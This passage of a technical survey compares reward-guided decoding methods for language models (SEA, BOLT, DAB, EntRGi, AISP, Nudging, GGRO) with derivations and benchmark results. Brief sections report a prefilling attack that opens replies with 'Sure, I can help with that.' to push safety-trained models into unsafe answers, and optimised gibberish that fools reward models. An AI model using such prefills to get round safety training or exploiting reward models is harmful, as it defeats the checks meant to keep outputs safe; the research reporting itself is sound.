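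Ordinary decoding avoids this because the model conditions the second word on the first. Diffusion models do have this problem. In an example from *ParallelBench* (2025), a model that should write "New York" or "Mexico City" may produce "New City". *Mean-Field Parallel Decoding for Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how neighbouring positions with similar distributions end up with redundant or incompatible words.

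Picking the most likely token at each position separately can produce incoherent text. For example, if a film title is "Harry Potter" with probability 40%, "Star Wars" with 35% and "Star Trek" with 25%, the most likely first word is "Star", at 60%, and the most likely second word is "Potter", at 40%. Choosing both gives "Star Potter", which has zero probability under the original distribution.

The cost of ignoring these links has an exact measure, the total correlation:

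$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{m} H(Y_i) - H(Y_1, \dots, Y_m)$$

It is the sum of the entropies of the $m$ positions minus the entropy of the whole group. In the city example each position has an entropy of $\log 2$, and so does the pair, which leaves $C = \log 2$, or one bit. If $P$ is the true joint distribution, $P_i$ its distribution at position $i$, and $q_i$ the distribution from which the program draws, then

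$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P \,\Big\|\, \prod_i q_i\Big) = C + \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, q_i)$$

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves this identity. Better predictions at each position can reduce the sum on the right to zero, but they don't remove $C$, the loss from independent draws, whose size depends on the text. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) concludes that a diffusion model should reveal strongly linked words in an order that respects their dependence.

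Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, estimated $C$ for sets of tokens in four diffusion models and computed it exactly for a subset of them. In three of the four models, the estimates ranked the sets in much the same way as the exact values but were too low, by a median of 0.4 to 1.1 bits on prose and on text that was otherwise still masked. They also point out that the distributions at individual positions can limit $C$ but can't determine it. For example, two positions that are each split evenly between two words might be unrelated, with $C = 0$, or might hold the two halves of a city's name, with $C > 0$.

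SEA is less prone to this problem than a method that fills every position in a single step. Each update accounts for the current words at all positions, and the base model's likelihood penalises mismatched pairs. But simultaneous updates can still overshoot. If the current text is "New Angeles", changing either the first word to "Los" or the second to "York" would raise the likelihood, but making both changes gives "Los York". Small steps make this less likely, because one word will often change before the other.

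The top-k mask can catch remaining clashes if the program applies it from left to right. Once the text contains "New", the base model is unlikely to rank "Angeles" among the top ten next tokens. Clashes between distant words are harder to catch this way, since a plural verb can still be a likely next token after an update has made its subject singular.

### Noise in the long tail

A language model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that would make no sense at a given position. Each has a tiny probability, but together they can matter. Suppose this tail holds 0.1% of the probability, and the program adds independent Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 to its logits. The expected mass of the tail, before renormalising, grows by a factor of

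$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\epsilon}] = e^{\sigma^2/2} = e^{2} \approx 7.4$$

The noise is as likely to lower a logit as to raise it. But raising a logit by 2 multiplies the token's weight by 7.4, while lowering it by 2 removes only part of the small weight the token already had. After renormalisation, the tail holds about 0.73% of the probability.

If $m$ positions in a 100-token response receive this noise, the chance of at least one tail token is

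$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100-m}\,(1 - 0.0073)^{m}$$

| Edited positions | No mask | Mask at edited positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 15% | 9% |
| 100 | 52% | 0% |

*Chance of at least one tail token in an invented 100-token response.*

The example assumes that the tail consists of many unlikely tokens, so their total probability stays close to its expected value, and that the logits of the likely tokens do not change. It also assumes that the program samples from the full distribution and that an odd token doesn't affect later ones. The standard deviation of 2 is for the total noise. Fifty updates would produce it if each added noise with a standard deviation of 0.28 and nothing pulled the logits back.

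The table's last column shows the effect of a top-k mask that excludes the whole tail at the edited positions. The mask reverses the ranking, because a response with 100 edited positions now has no tail tokens, while ordinary sampling without a mask still has a 10% chance of producing one. The risk to fluency in this example therefore depends on combining many noisy edits with unmasked sampling. Taking the highest-scoring token instead of sampling also removes most of the risk, because a token with a tiny probability would need enormous noise to rank first.

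Neither safeguard prevents noise from reordering plausible tokens. In the wine example, the logit for "Yes" is 2 points above that for "No". If both receive noise with a standard deviation of 2, "No" overtakes "Yes" about 24% of the time. A mask with $k = 10$ would allow this swap, and the $k = 1,000$ that Yuan and colleagues used for mathematics would also allow much stranger tokens.

The gradient affects unlikely tokens less than the noise does, because the softmax scales each token's gradient by its current probability. Adam can partly undo this scaling. At SEA's step size of 0.1, fifty steps in the same direction would raise a logit by about 5, multiplying the token's odds by nearly 150. Yuan and colleagues do not report how often this happens to unsuitable tokens.

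The multiplication by 7.4 is exact under the stated assumptions, but its relevance to real systems is conjecture. In SEA's ablations on the 1B base model, removing the noise raised the share of harmful responses from 5.58% to 6.73% and lowered the share of truthful answers from 78% to 75%. These small changes suggest that the noise is useful when a mask is in place, but the tests didn't measure fluency.

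An ablation by Lin and Zhang provides the closest evidence on unlikely tokens. Their method normally inserts the token that the reward gradient ranks highest. When they instead sampled from the gradient-based distribution, they report that this frequently introduced incoherent or unlikely tokens. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 95% to 89%, and successful attacks on a safety test rose from 26.0% to 29.7%. The ablation changed how the method chose inserted tokens, so it supports the general concern about sampling from a noisy gradient but does not test dense logit updates.

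### How changes add up over a response

The KL divergence gives a way to total the changes at different positions. Let $q$ be the steered model and $\pi$ the original, both writing from left to right. Each assigns a response the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

$$\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

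Averaging over responses from $q$ gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim q}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

At an unedited position, the two next-token distributions are identical, so every log ratio in the divergence is 0 and the position adds nothing to the total. Swapping the probabilities of "Yes" and "Maybe" in the wine example adds 0.42, so changes of that size at 10 positions add 4.2, and at 100 positions they add 42.

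Making fewer edits does not guarantee a smaller total, because the total also depends on how much each edit adds. Forcing the model to use a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds $-\log 0.001$, or 6.9. Ten such tokens add 69, more than the hundred mild changes do.

The chain rule also gives reason to doubt one of SEA's reported results. Yuan and colleagues report a KL divergence of 3.91 for SEA and 3.86 for best-of-128, which would mean that the two methods stay about equally close to the base model. Their best-of-N values match the standard formula for a whole response, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. But in their worked example, SEA had a divergence of around 5 at most of 49 positions, which adds up to roughly 245, so 3.91 can't be a total for a whole response. It may be an average per position, in which case they are comparing a per-position average with a whole-response total.

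The starting distributions depended on the words of the original draft. When an update turns a harmful draft into a refusal, many of the refusal's words look unlikely in the old context even if they form a fluent sentence. A total of 245 therefore doesn't prove that the text was incoherent.

### Odd tokens as context

In sequential decoding, an odd word can affect the rest of the response even if the program never intervenes again. The divergence computed with the chain rule doesn't include this effect, because later positions still use the original model's next-token distribution, even though the changed context may lead to strange text.

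Later tokens depend on earlier ones by construction, and prefilling attacks show that the influence can be strong. Lin and Zhang began each response to a harmful request with "Sure, I can help with that." Despite its safety training, Llama 3.1 8B went on to give an unsafe response 54% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a model from another family, did so 25% of the time on a smaller set, so the strength of the effect varies. These openings were grammatical, though, so the results don't show that one broken phrase leads to another.

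The claim that incoherence spreads is a conjecture. If each odd token leads, on average, to $b$ further odd tokens, and $b$ is less than 1, then the expected total from one initial odd token is $1/(1-b)$, including the first. That total is two when $b = 0.5$ and ten when $b = 0.9$. A capable model may have a low $b$ because its training text contains many typing errors followed by normal sentences.

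In one of SEA's published examples, the answer stays coherent after a local error. The response about flying reindeer contains the phrase "a natural adaptations, for the snow and ice", followed by an explanation that reindeer have no wings. However, the final rewrite may have repaired worse damage.

This mechanism also applies differently to dense updates than the critics' argument suggests, because SEA revises all positions together and later updates can correct an earlier word. Odd tokens in SEA still become context when the base model calculates the likelihood of the words that follow, and again when it rewrites the text. A method that inserts a token and continues from left to right cannot revise that token unless it generates alternatives and compares them.

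### High rewards for unnatural text

The reward model can make all of these problems worse by giving bad text a high score. Wang and colleagues warn that its scores are most trustworthy on text similar to the base model's output, and that optimisation can move a response away from such text. Following the gradient can then raise the score without improving the response.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that optimised gibberish can outscore GPT-5's reference answers on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in Lin and Zhang's main experiments. Random tokens received an average reward of −3.42, against 17.48 for the reference answers. The reward model usually gives nonsense a low score, but enough optimisation can find exceptions. It remains uncertain whether a few dozen gradient steps from a fluent draft would produce such text.

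Text can also earn an undeserved reward while remaining readable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long mathematical answer that was wrong and ignored the required format, yet scored in the 99.8th percentile of all responses. That paper studies best-of-N, where mistakes are usually fluent because the base model wrote every candidate. Gradient methods change the model's logits, so their mistakes may also be incoherent.

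Tejaswi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that too much gradient pressure lowers quality. They varied the number of gradient steps before each round of filling in tokens and had a separate model judge the results. The judge's scores improved up to about three or four steps and collapsed beyond four, even though the reward on prompts from RewardBench 2 kept improving until about five. However, the judge rated overall quality, not fluency alone, and their method forms soft tokens differently from SEA.

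Stopping early is one safeguard, and the base model's likelihood term is another. When Yuan and colleagues removed that term from SEA on the 1B base model, harmful responses rose from 5.58% to 12.69% and truthful answers fell from 78% to 71%. The average reward also fell, so the term seems to help the search find good responses as well as restrain it.

Even with the likelihood term, the objective can still favor much less fluent text if its reward is high enough. SEA raised the 1B base model's average reward on AdvBench by 6.8 points. With $\alpha = 10$, that gain would offset each token in a 50-token response becoming about a quarter as likely under the base model.

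## The case for constraining the gradient at every position

SEA picks words directly from the updated logits, and the base model doesn't generate text from left to right until the final rewrite. Other methods also use a gradient at every position, but only to adjust the logits as the language model regenerates the response from left to right. On this view, a method can apply gradients at every position as long as the language model still controls the wording.

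Generating text from left to right helps prevent clashes such as "Los York", even when the gradient pushes towards them. If the gradient changes "New" to "Los", the model computes the next word's logits with "Los" as context. If these logits put "Angeles" 8 points above "York", a leftover push of 3 points towards "York" still leaves "Angeles" 5 points ahead.

### Biases added during ordinary decoding

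An early method of this kind was PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models; Dathathri et al., 2020). It used gradients from an attribute classifier, such as one for positive sentiment, to adjust the language model's hidden states, the internal values from which the model computes its logits. In *BOLT*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) call the need for a specially trained classifier a drawback, although they trained classifiers for their own sentiment and toxicity tests.

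BOLT leaves the hidden states alone and adds a bias to the logits. Each position $t$ of a response with $L$ tokens has its own bias vector $c_t$, with one number per vocabulary entry:

$$\tilde{z}_t = z_t + w_t\, c_t, \qquad w_t = 1 - \frac{t}{L}$$

The program decodes the whole response, taking the highest-scoring token at each step and feeding it back into the model. It then scores the text, uses the straight-through estimator to carry the gradient back to the biases, adjusts them and decodes again. It stops when the text satisfies the constraint or after a fixed number of rounds. The score includes a fluency term, which is higher for text to which GPT2-large assigns higher probability.

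The weights decrease over the response because early biases already influence later tokens through the context. In a 20-token response, the weight is 0.95 at the first token and zero at the last. Liu and colleagues tried several schedules and found this one worked best.

BOLT did better than COLD, the older method that moves the logits of a whole passage together, when both had to continue prompts with positive or negative sentiment. BOLT's texts had a perplexity of 8.12, against 9.09 for COLD, and an outside classifier found the intended sentiment in 80% of them, against 55%. BOLT also ran about seven times faster. In a test of avoiding toxic text, human judges picked BOLT's output as the most fluent in 51.0% of cases, COLD's in 31.5%, and that of MuCola, a method that updates embeddings, in 17.5%.

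Decoding in order reduced the damage to fluency but didn't remove it. In the toxicity test, unsteered GPT2-large had a perplexity of 6.64, compared with 12.77 for BOLT and 17.12 for COLD.

BOLT also did worse when the constraint was hard to meet. On CommonGen, which requires a sentence containing several given words (4.5 on average), its perplexity rose to 34.63, compared with COLD's 18.55. Liu and colleagues explain that BOLT needed more rounds to include every word, and that the extra optimisation disrupted the model's original output. However, COLD repeated itself far more often on this task, and repetition lowers perplexity, which makes the two scores harder to compare.

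### Discrete auto-regressive biasing

*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) keeps biased decoding but finds the biases differently. BOLT adjusts its biases in small continuous steps. Discrete auto-regressive biasing (DAB) instead uses the gradient to choose an actual token for each position, called a bias token, and then steers the language model towards tokens similar in meaning to it.

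The method defines a joint distribution over the response $y$ and a sequence of bias tokens $b$ of the same length:

$$P(y, b \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x, b)\, \exp\big(f(b \mid x)\big)$$

A higher $f$ means that a text satisfies the constraint better. The bias sequence $b$ has to score well on $f$ but doesn't have to be readable, because the program never outputs it. The program uses Gibbs sampling, alternating between choosing $b$ given $y$ and writing $y$ given $b$.

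#### From a Langevin update to a token

The bias tokens come from the discrete Langevin proposal, a 2022 method that adapts the Langevin update to variables with a fixed list of values. Lin and Zhang, who reuse the formula in their own method, give the derivation. It starts with an ordinary Langevin update of a continuous variable $\theta$, with step size $\eta$ and standard Gaussian noise $\xi$:

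$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla f(\theta) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$

The new point is therefore a draw from a Gaussian distribution centred a little way up the slope:

$$q(\theta' \mid \theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\eta}\Big\lVert \theta' - \theta - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla f(\theta)\Big\rVert^2\Big)$$

For text, $\theta$ is a table with one row per position, and a single 1 in each row marks the current token. A Gaussian draw would practically never produce such a row. The discrete version keeps the formula for $q$ but allows only rows that represent actual tokens. The squared distance is a sum over rows, so the program can treat each position separately.

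Take position $t$, where the current token is $a$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to that row. For a candidate token $v$, the exponent expands to

$$\frac{1}{2}\,g_t^\top(e_v - e_a) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert e_v - e_a\rVert^2 - \frac{\eta}{8}\lVert g_t\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the softmax normalises the scores. The squared distance between two different rows is always 2, which leaves

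$$\text{score}(v) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{2}(g_{t,v} - g_{t,a}) - \frac{1}{\eta} & v \neq a \\ 0 & v = a \end{cases}$$

A candidate token is more likely to be chosen when the slope in its direction is steeper, and every change of token carries the same penalty of $1/\eta$. In the wine example, suppose the current token is "Yes" and the gradient is 0 for "Yes", 1 for "Maybe" and 2 for "No". With $\eta = 0.5$, the program keeps "Yes" with probability 63% and draws "No" with probability 23%.

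Because the proposal works well only for very small steps, Lin and Zhang drop the penalty. In the example, the probability of keeping "Yes" then falls to 19%, and that of drawing "No" rises to 51%. With a temperature $\tau$ to control how sharply the draw favours the best candidates, the formula that Pynadath and Zhang use is

$$b_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}_{v}\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\, g_{t,v}\,(1 - e_{a,v})\Big)$$

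where $e_{a,v}$ is 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. The current token therefore has a score of 0, and any other token has a score of $g_{t,v}/\tau$.

The derivation gives new tokens a score proportional to $g_{t,v} - g_{t,a}$, but this last formula leaves out $g_{t,a}$ as a simplification. Leaving it out doesn't affect the odds between any two new tokens, but changes the odds of keeping the current token unless $g_{t,a}$ is zero. If the constraint already strongly favours the current token, the formula makes that token too easy to replace.

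#### From a bias token to the logits

The language model's probabilities do not appear in the proposal, so a bias token may make no sense in its place. For example, the gradient may favour "wonderful" where the text so far ends in "an". DAB avoids inserting the token itself. For each vocabulary entry $v$, the program computes the squared distance $d_t(v)$ between the embedding of $v$ and the embedding of the bias token. It then decodes from left to right and picks

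$$y_t = \arg\max_{v}\big(z_t(v) - w_t\, r_t\, d_t(v)\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\lVert z_t\rVert}{\lVert d_t\rVert}$$

The factor $r_t$ scales the distances to the same size as the logits, and the weight $w_t$ sets how much they count. If the embedding of "excellent" is close to that of "wonderful", the model can write "an excellent" and satisfy both the grammar and the constraint.

In the wine example, suppose the bias token is "No" and the squared distances are 2 for "Yes", 1 for "Maybe" and 0 for "No". The logits are also 2, 1 and 0, so they have the same overall size as the distances and $r_t = 1$. With a weight of 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model still answers "Yes". With a weight of 1.5, they are −1, −0.5 and 0, and the answer becomes "No". Raising the weight therefore increases the gradient's influence relative to the base model's logits.

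One run of DAB works as follows:

1. The base model writes a draft by ordinary decoding.
2. A backward pass through the constraint function gives the gradient at every position.
3. The program draws a bias token for each position, all in parallel.
4. The base model writes a new response from left to right with the distance penalties in place.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 and returns the response that best satisfies the constraint.

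Two shortcuts make this a search for good text rather than an exact sampler. The correct distribution for the bias tokens includes the factor $\pi(y \mid x, b)$, and computing it would require running the language model for every possible bias sequence. Pynadath and Zhang instead start the bias sequence at the current response and take a single step, assuming that bias tokens close to the response are consistent with it. They also pick the highest-scoring token when writing the response, although Gibbs sampling calls for a random draw.

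#### Results against COLD and BOLT

The tests covered sentiment, toxicity and the use of given keywords. A classifier estimated the probability that each text was grammatical.

| Task and measure of control | Method | Control | Grammar | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment (higher is better) | COLD | 0.515 | 0.731 | 15.9 |
| | BOLT | 0.747 | 0.874 | 9.9 |
| | DAB | 0.894 | 0.860 | 11.8 |
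| Maximum toxicity (lower is better) | COLD | 0.266 | 0.667 | 38.9 |
| | BOLT | 0.264 | 0.830 | 27.3 |
| | DAB | 0.211 | 0.806 | 25.6 |
| Relevance to keywords (higher is better) | COLD | 0.812 | 0.205 | 242.0 |
| | BOLT | 0.829 | 0.705 | 32.0 |
| | DAB | 0.830 | 0.726 | 23.4 |

*Results from Pynadath and Zhang. The sentiment score comes from a classifier that did not guide the methods.*

DAB had the best control on all three tasks. BOLT led on fluency in the sentiment task, DAB led in the keyword task, and each led on one fluency measure in the toxicity task. Pynadath and Zhang attribute the usual trade-off between fluency and control to sampling in continuous space, but BOLT also uses continuous updates, and its text was much more fluent than COLD's. The largest gain in fluency therefore seems to come from decoding in order, while the discrete bias tokens mainly improve control.

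The perplexity values depend heavily on the set-up. On keyword tasks with the same number of topics and keywords, Liu and colleagues reported a perplexity of 15.93 for COLD and 8.94 for BOLT, both a small fraction of the values in the table. BOLT was more fluent than COLD in both papers, which is more informative than the size of the gap in either one.

Discrete tokens have a clearer advantage in speed. An early bias in BOLT affects every later token, so BOLT has to backpropagate through the whole decoding process. DAB takes the gradient at the finished tokens and needs no backward pass through the language model. It produced 23.2 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT.

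DAB was also more stable. Over 50 rounds, BOLT changed fewer and fewer tokens per round and its perplexity got worse. DAB kept changing tokens without losing fluency. Pynadath and Zhang attribute the difference to the mismatch between continuous updates and discrete text. Another possible reason is that DAB builds new biases every round, while BOLT keeps adjusting the same ones, which gives errors more chance to accumulate.

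None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences, and the sentiment and toxicity texts were at most 50 tokens long. Lin and Zhang doubt that the approach extends to chat responses, because they think updates at every position can make long responses unstable and large reward models have noisier gradients than a small classifier. But they didn't use DAB as a baseline, so their results don't show how it would perform with a chat reward model. DAB has some protection against a noisy gradient, since the language model can generate a different token when a bias token doesn't fit.

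### Mixing soft and actual tokens by entropy

A method can also constrain the gradient before it reaches the logits, by changing the reward model's input. Tejaswi and colleagues do this for diffusion language models. To limit both vocabulary error and approximation error, their method, EntRGi, gives the reward model a mixture of the soft token and an actual token sampled from the same distribution:

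$$e_t = (1 - \omega_t)\, e_{\text{soft}} + \omega_t\, e_{\text{hard}}, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{H_t}{\log |V|}$$

The weight $\omega_t$ is the entropy at that position divided by its maximum, so the mixture is mostly soft when one token has nearly all the probability and mostly the actual token when the probability is spread over many.

The approximation error shrinks to $\omega_t$ times that of the straight-through estimator, and the vocabulary error is at most $(1 - \omega_t)\lVert e_{\text{hard}} - e_{\text{soft}}\rVert$. This bound is small when entropy is very low or very high, but can be large in between. The maximum entropy for the diffusion model's vocabulary is about 11, while a position split evenly between "hot" and "cold" has an entropy of 0.69, so the mixture there is only 6% actual token and 94% the average of two opposites. The rule therefore protects the reward model much better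 from averages of thousands of words than from averages of two.

The diffusion model keeps control of the wording because the edits are temporary. At each step, the model computes distributions for all the masked positions, and the program makes a few gradient updates to their logits (three in the main experiments). The program then samples a token for the position with the lowest entropy and fixes that token in place. At the next step, the model computes new distributions that take the fixed token into account.

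Tejaswi and colleagues compared four methods, each of which generated four responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward.

| Prompts | No gradient (best-of-4) | Soft tokens only | Straight-through everywhere | EntRGi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 2.99 | 3.95 | 3.62 | 3.91 |
| JudgeBench | 1.65 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| RM-Bench | 5.11 | 5.45 | 5.11 | 5.70 |

*Average reward of the selected response at a temperature of 0.7, with a 7B diffusion model.*

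EntRGi beat the uniform straight-through method on all three sets of prompts, and beat soft tokens alone on two of them. At a temperature of 0.1, it had the highest reward on all three. But on RM-Bench at that temperature, its responses scored lower on average than unguided ones (2.75 against 3.02), so the gradient helped the best of four responses more than the typical one.

A separate judge model rated the responses from 1 to 5 on five criteria, one of which covered structure, clarity and fluency. At a temperature of 0.7, EntRGi's average ratings were 0.02 to 0.10 points higher than best-of-4's. The gradients therefore did not cause an obvious loss of quality, although a modest loss of fluency might not show in the average because only one of the five criteria covered it.

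Reversing the rule, so that uncertain positions received more of the soft token, lowered the average reward across all four responses on RewardBench 2 from 2.20 to 1.79. This supports using entropy as a guide.

The gain over best-of-4 also has to justify the extra computation. With three gradient updates per step, EntRGi generated responses at about half the speed of best-of-4. With one update, the two methods had nearly equal speeds and rewards. On 32 prompts, EntRGi scored 1.77 to best-of-4's 1.89 with a small reward model, and 2.64 to 2.49 with a larger one.

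Unlike SEA, EntRGi can also work when the language model and the reward model have different vocabularies. It assigns a zero embedding to any token that the reward model lacks, so only shared tokens contribute to the gradient. In a test with another diffusion model, the reward model lacked about half of the diffusion model's vocabulary, but EntRGi still reached a reward of 6.40 on RewardBench 2, compared with 5.34 for best-of-4.

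The mixing rule could replace the straight-through estimator in a method such as SEA, but the rest of the procedure is harder to transfer to a left-to-right model. A diffusion model provides a distribution for every unfinished position at each step, so the reward model always has a full-length response to score. A left-to-right model provides only the next-token distribution, and getting the later ones would require a complete draft. Those distributions would depend on the exact words of the draft and become outdated when an earlier word changed.

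The diffusion model also fixes its most certain tokens first and leaves uncertain ones until it has more context, whereas a left-to-right model must choose the next token even if it is the most uncertain one in the response.

### Estimating a direction from sampled rewards

Pushing at every position does not require a reward gradient. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, estimate a useful direction by trying random pushes and scoring the results. Their method, AISP, acts on the pre-logits, the vector from which the model's last layer computes the logits. It runs as follows:

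1. For each of $n$ responses, the program draws a random vector $v_t$ for every position, from a Gaussian distribution with mean $u_t$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The means start at zero.
2. The base model writes each response from left to right, with $v_t$ added to its pre-logits at position $t$.
3. The reward model scores the finished responses.
4. The program averages the random vectors, giving more weight to those that led to high rewards, and uses the averages as the new means.
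5. After repeating these steps, it returns the response with the highest reward from any round.

The weight of response $i$ is

$$\bar{w}_i \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\, r(x, y^{i}) - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t^\top v_t^{i}\Big)$$

The second term corrects for drawing the vectors around $u_t$ instead of zero, and Kanai and colleagues weaken it in practice for numerical stability. It is zero in the first round, so three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would have weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 at $\alpha = 1$. If $\alpha$ is very large, the best response has all the weight, and a single round amounts to best-of-N.

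The weighted average points roughly in the direction that increases the reward, so it can be used like a gradient. Because the reward model scores only complete, ordinary text, it doesn't need soft tokens, a backward pass or a vocabulary shared with the base model. However, the method needs many responses, because each one provides only a single reward and these rewards are used to estimate a direction at every position.

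The penalty for moving away from the original model is also a sum over positions. It is proportional to the KL divergence between noise with the new means and noise centred on zero, which equals $\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t \lVert u_t\rVert^2$.

AISP adds noise at every position, but most of its pushes don't change the model's top token. Kanai and colleagues held the preceding text fixed and compared the top token with and without the push. In early rounds, it changed at only about 10% of positions. The share rose later, but many positions still kept their original token.

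In the main tests, AISP generated 1,024 responses in 32 rounds of 32, and best-of-N generated the same total. AISP achieved a higher average reward than standard best-of-N in all twelve combinations of base model, reward model and dataset. The gap ranged from 0.02 points on HH-RLHF to 1.04 on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Both of these results used the base model Gemma 3 4B, but with different reward models.

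AISP also scored far above RE-Control, which shifts the pre-logits along the gradient of a value model. In the test where AISP beat best-of-N by the most, its average reward was −2.39 and RE-Control's was −9.97. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using sampling instead of gradients, because RE-Control also depends on how well its value model predicts the final reward.

AISP's extra reward did not always lead to better responses. In GPT-4's comparisons on the Stanford prompts, AISP's responses beat best-of-N's in all six combinations, by 1 to 14 percentage points. On HH-RLHF, AISP won three combinations, tied two and narrowly lost one.

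## The case for inserting a few tokens chosen by reward gradients

AISP intervenes at every position, but most of its interventions leave the model's top token unchanged. Lin and Zhang's method, Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO), leaves most positions alone and intervenes only where the base model is uncertain. There it uses the reward gradient to choose one actual token, and the model then continues with ordinary decoding. Lin and Zhang argue that this keeps the text stable, while the gradient leads to good responses that the base model would rarely sample.

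The gradient formula comes from Pynadath and Zhang's DAB. The idea of intervening at uncertain positions comes from Nudging, which uses neither gradients nor a reward model.

### Nudging with a small aligned model

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) wanted a large pretrained model to follow instructions without further training. They use "aligned" mainly for models trained to follow instructions. Earlier research had found that training a model this way changes its predictions at only a small share of positions, mostly at words that set the style or structure of an answer. If a program could find those positions, a much smaller aligned model might fill them.

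To test this, Fei and colleagues had aligned models answer questions and checked how the pretrained versions ranked each model's preferred tokens. They counted a position as changed by alignment if the aligned model's top token was not among the pretrained model's top three. The pretrained model was usually uncertain at these positions. Its top token had a probability below 0.5 at more than 80% of them, compared with only 11% of all positions.

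Small and large aligned models also tended to agree at these positions. For Llama 2 and Gemma 2, the large model's top token was among the small model's top three at 58% to 88% of them, depending on the task. For OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the figure was only 38% to 47%.

In Nudging, the large model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then supplies the next word, and the large model continues. In one example, the small model started the answer to a maths problem with "Sure, I'd" and added "So, let's" a little later. The large model then solved the problem step by step, whereas without help it had given a wrong answer straight away.

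| Models (large, small) | Large pretrained model | Small aligned model | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

*Average accuracy (%) on eleven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, from Fei and colleagues.*

In most cases, only about 10% of the tokens came from the small model. With Gemma 2, 5% was enough to recover 93% of the large aligned model's performance. Nudging the 70B Llama model took about 15% more computation than running it alone. The two models could also come from different families. Gemma 2 27B solved 65.3% of GSM8K problems with help from the 7B Llama 2 chat model, which solved 25.5% by itself.

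These gains partly reflect better formatting, which is useful but isn't the same as better reasoning. For the mathematics tasks, Fei and colleagues took the last number in a response as its answer. A pretrained model often continues with a new question after answering the one it received, so this method could mark a correct answer wrong. Nudging helps because the small model can end the response at the right point.

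Lin and Zhang wanted a method that needs only a reward model, so they replaced the small aligned model with a reward gradient. They did not compare GGRO with Nudging, saying that Nudging needs an extra model. The replacement removes a source of fluency, because the small model in Nudging generates a word to continue the text so far, whereas the reward gradient contains no estimate of how likely a token is to come next.

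### Which positions count as uncertain

GGRO measures uncertainty by entropy instead of the top token's probability. The threshold is 1.5 for the safety and helpfulness tests and 2.0 for the reasoning tests. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to even choices among about 4.5 tokens and 7.4 tokens, respectively.

The two measures can lead to different decisions about when to intervene. If three tokens each have a probability of one third, Nudging with a threshold of 0.4 would intervene, but GGRO would not, because the entropy is only 1.10. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and a hundred others share the rest equally, the entropy is 3.0, so GGRO would intervene and Nudging would not.

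An entropy threshold can therefore miss important choices. An even split between "Yes" and "No" has an entropy of 0.69, well below 1.5, even if one answer is safe and the other is dangerous. With four or fewer possible tokens, the entropy cannot reach 1.5. A position with many harmless synonyms can easily exceed it.

The evidence from Nudging also applies only in part to GGRO. Fei and colleagues studied pretrained models and found that uncertainty marked the positions where instruction training would change the next word. GGRO's base models have already had that training, so their remaining uncertainty may have other causes. GGRO therefore needs separate evidence that uncertain positions are good places to intervene.

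### One segment, step by step

GGRO builds a response in segments, each of which ends where the next token is uncertain. Suppose the base model is answering the question about wine and pills and has written "Mixing wine with these pills is". The entropy at the next position is 1.9, above the threshold of 1.5, so a new segment starts there. The program then works as follows:

1. The base model writes a version of the segment, taking its most likely token each time, until it reaches another uncertain position.
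2. The reward model scores the text, and a backward pass gives a derivative for every vocabulary entry at the segment's first position.
3. From a shortlist of 25 candidates, the program picks the token with the highest gradient score. This is the nudging token.
4. The base model writes the segment again, with the nudging token as its first token.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, taking the gradient at the latest version each time, until it has eight versions.
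6. It keeps the version with the highest reward and moves on to the next segment.

| Version | Source of the first token | Segment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base model | usually fine. | −1.2 |
| 2 | Gradient | not recommended. | 2.4 |
| 3 | Gradient | dangerous, so ask your pharmacist first. | 3.1 |
| 4 | Gradient | rarely a problem. | −0.8 |

*Four of the eight versions of an invented segment.*

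If the other four versions scored below 3.1, the response would become "Mixing wine with these pills is dangerous, so ask your pharmacist first." In version 4, the gradient pointed to "rarely", but that word lowered the reward. The program wasted some computation on it but did not use it.

The nudging token replaces the first token that the base model would have written, although Lin and Zhang describe it as an insertion. The base model then writes a new continuation to the end of the segment, so the program never inserts a word into a finished sentence. The program does not revise a segment after accepting it.

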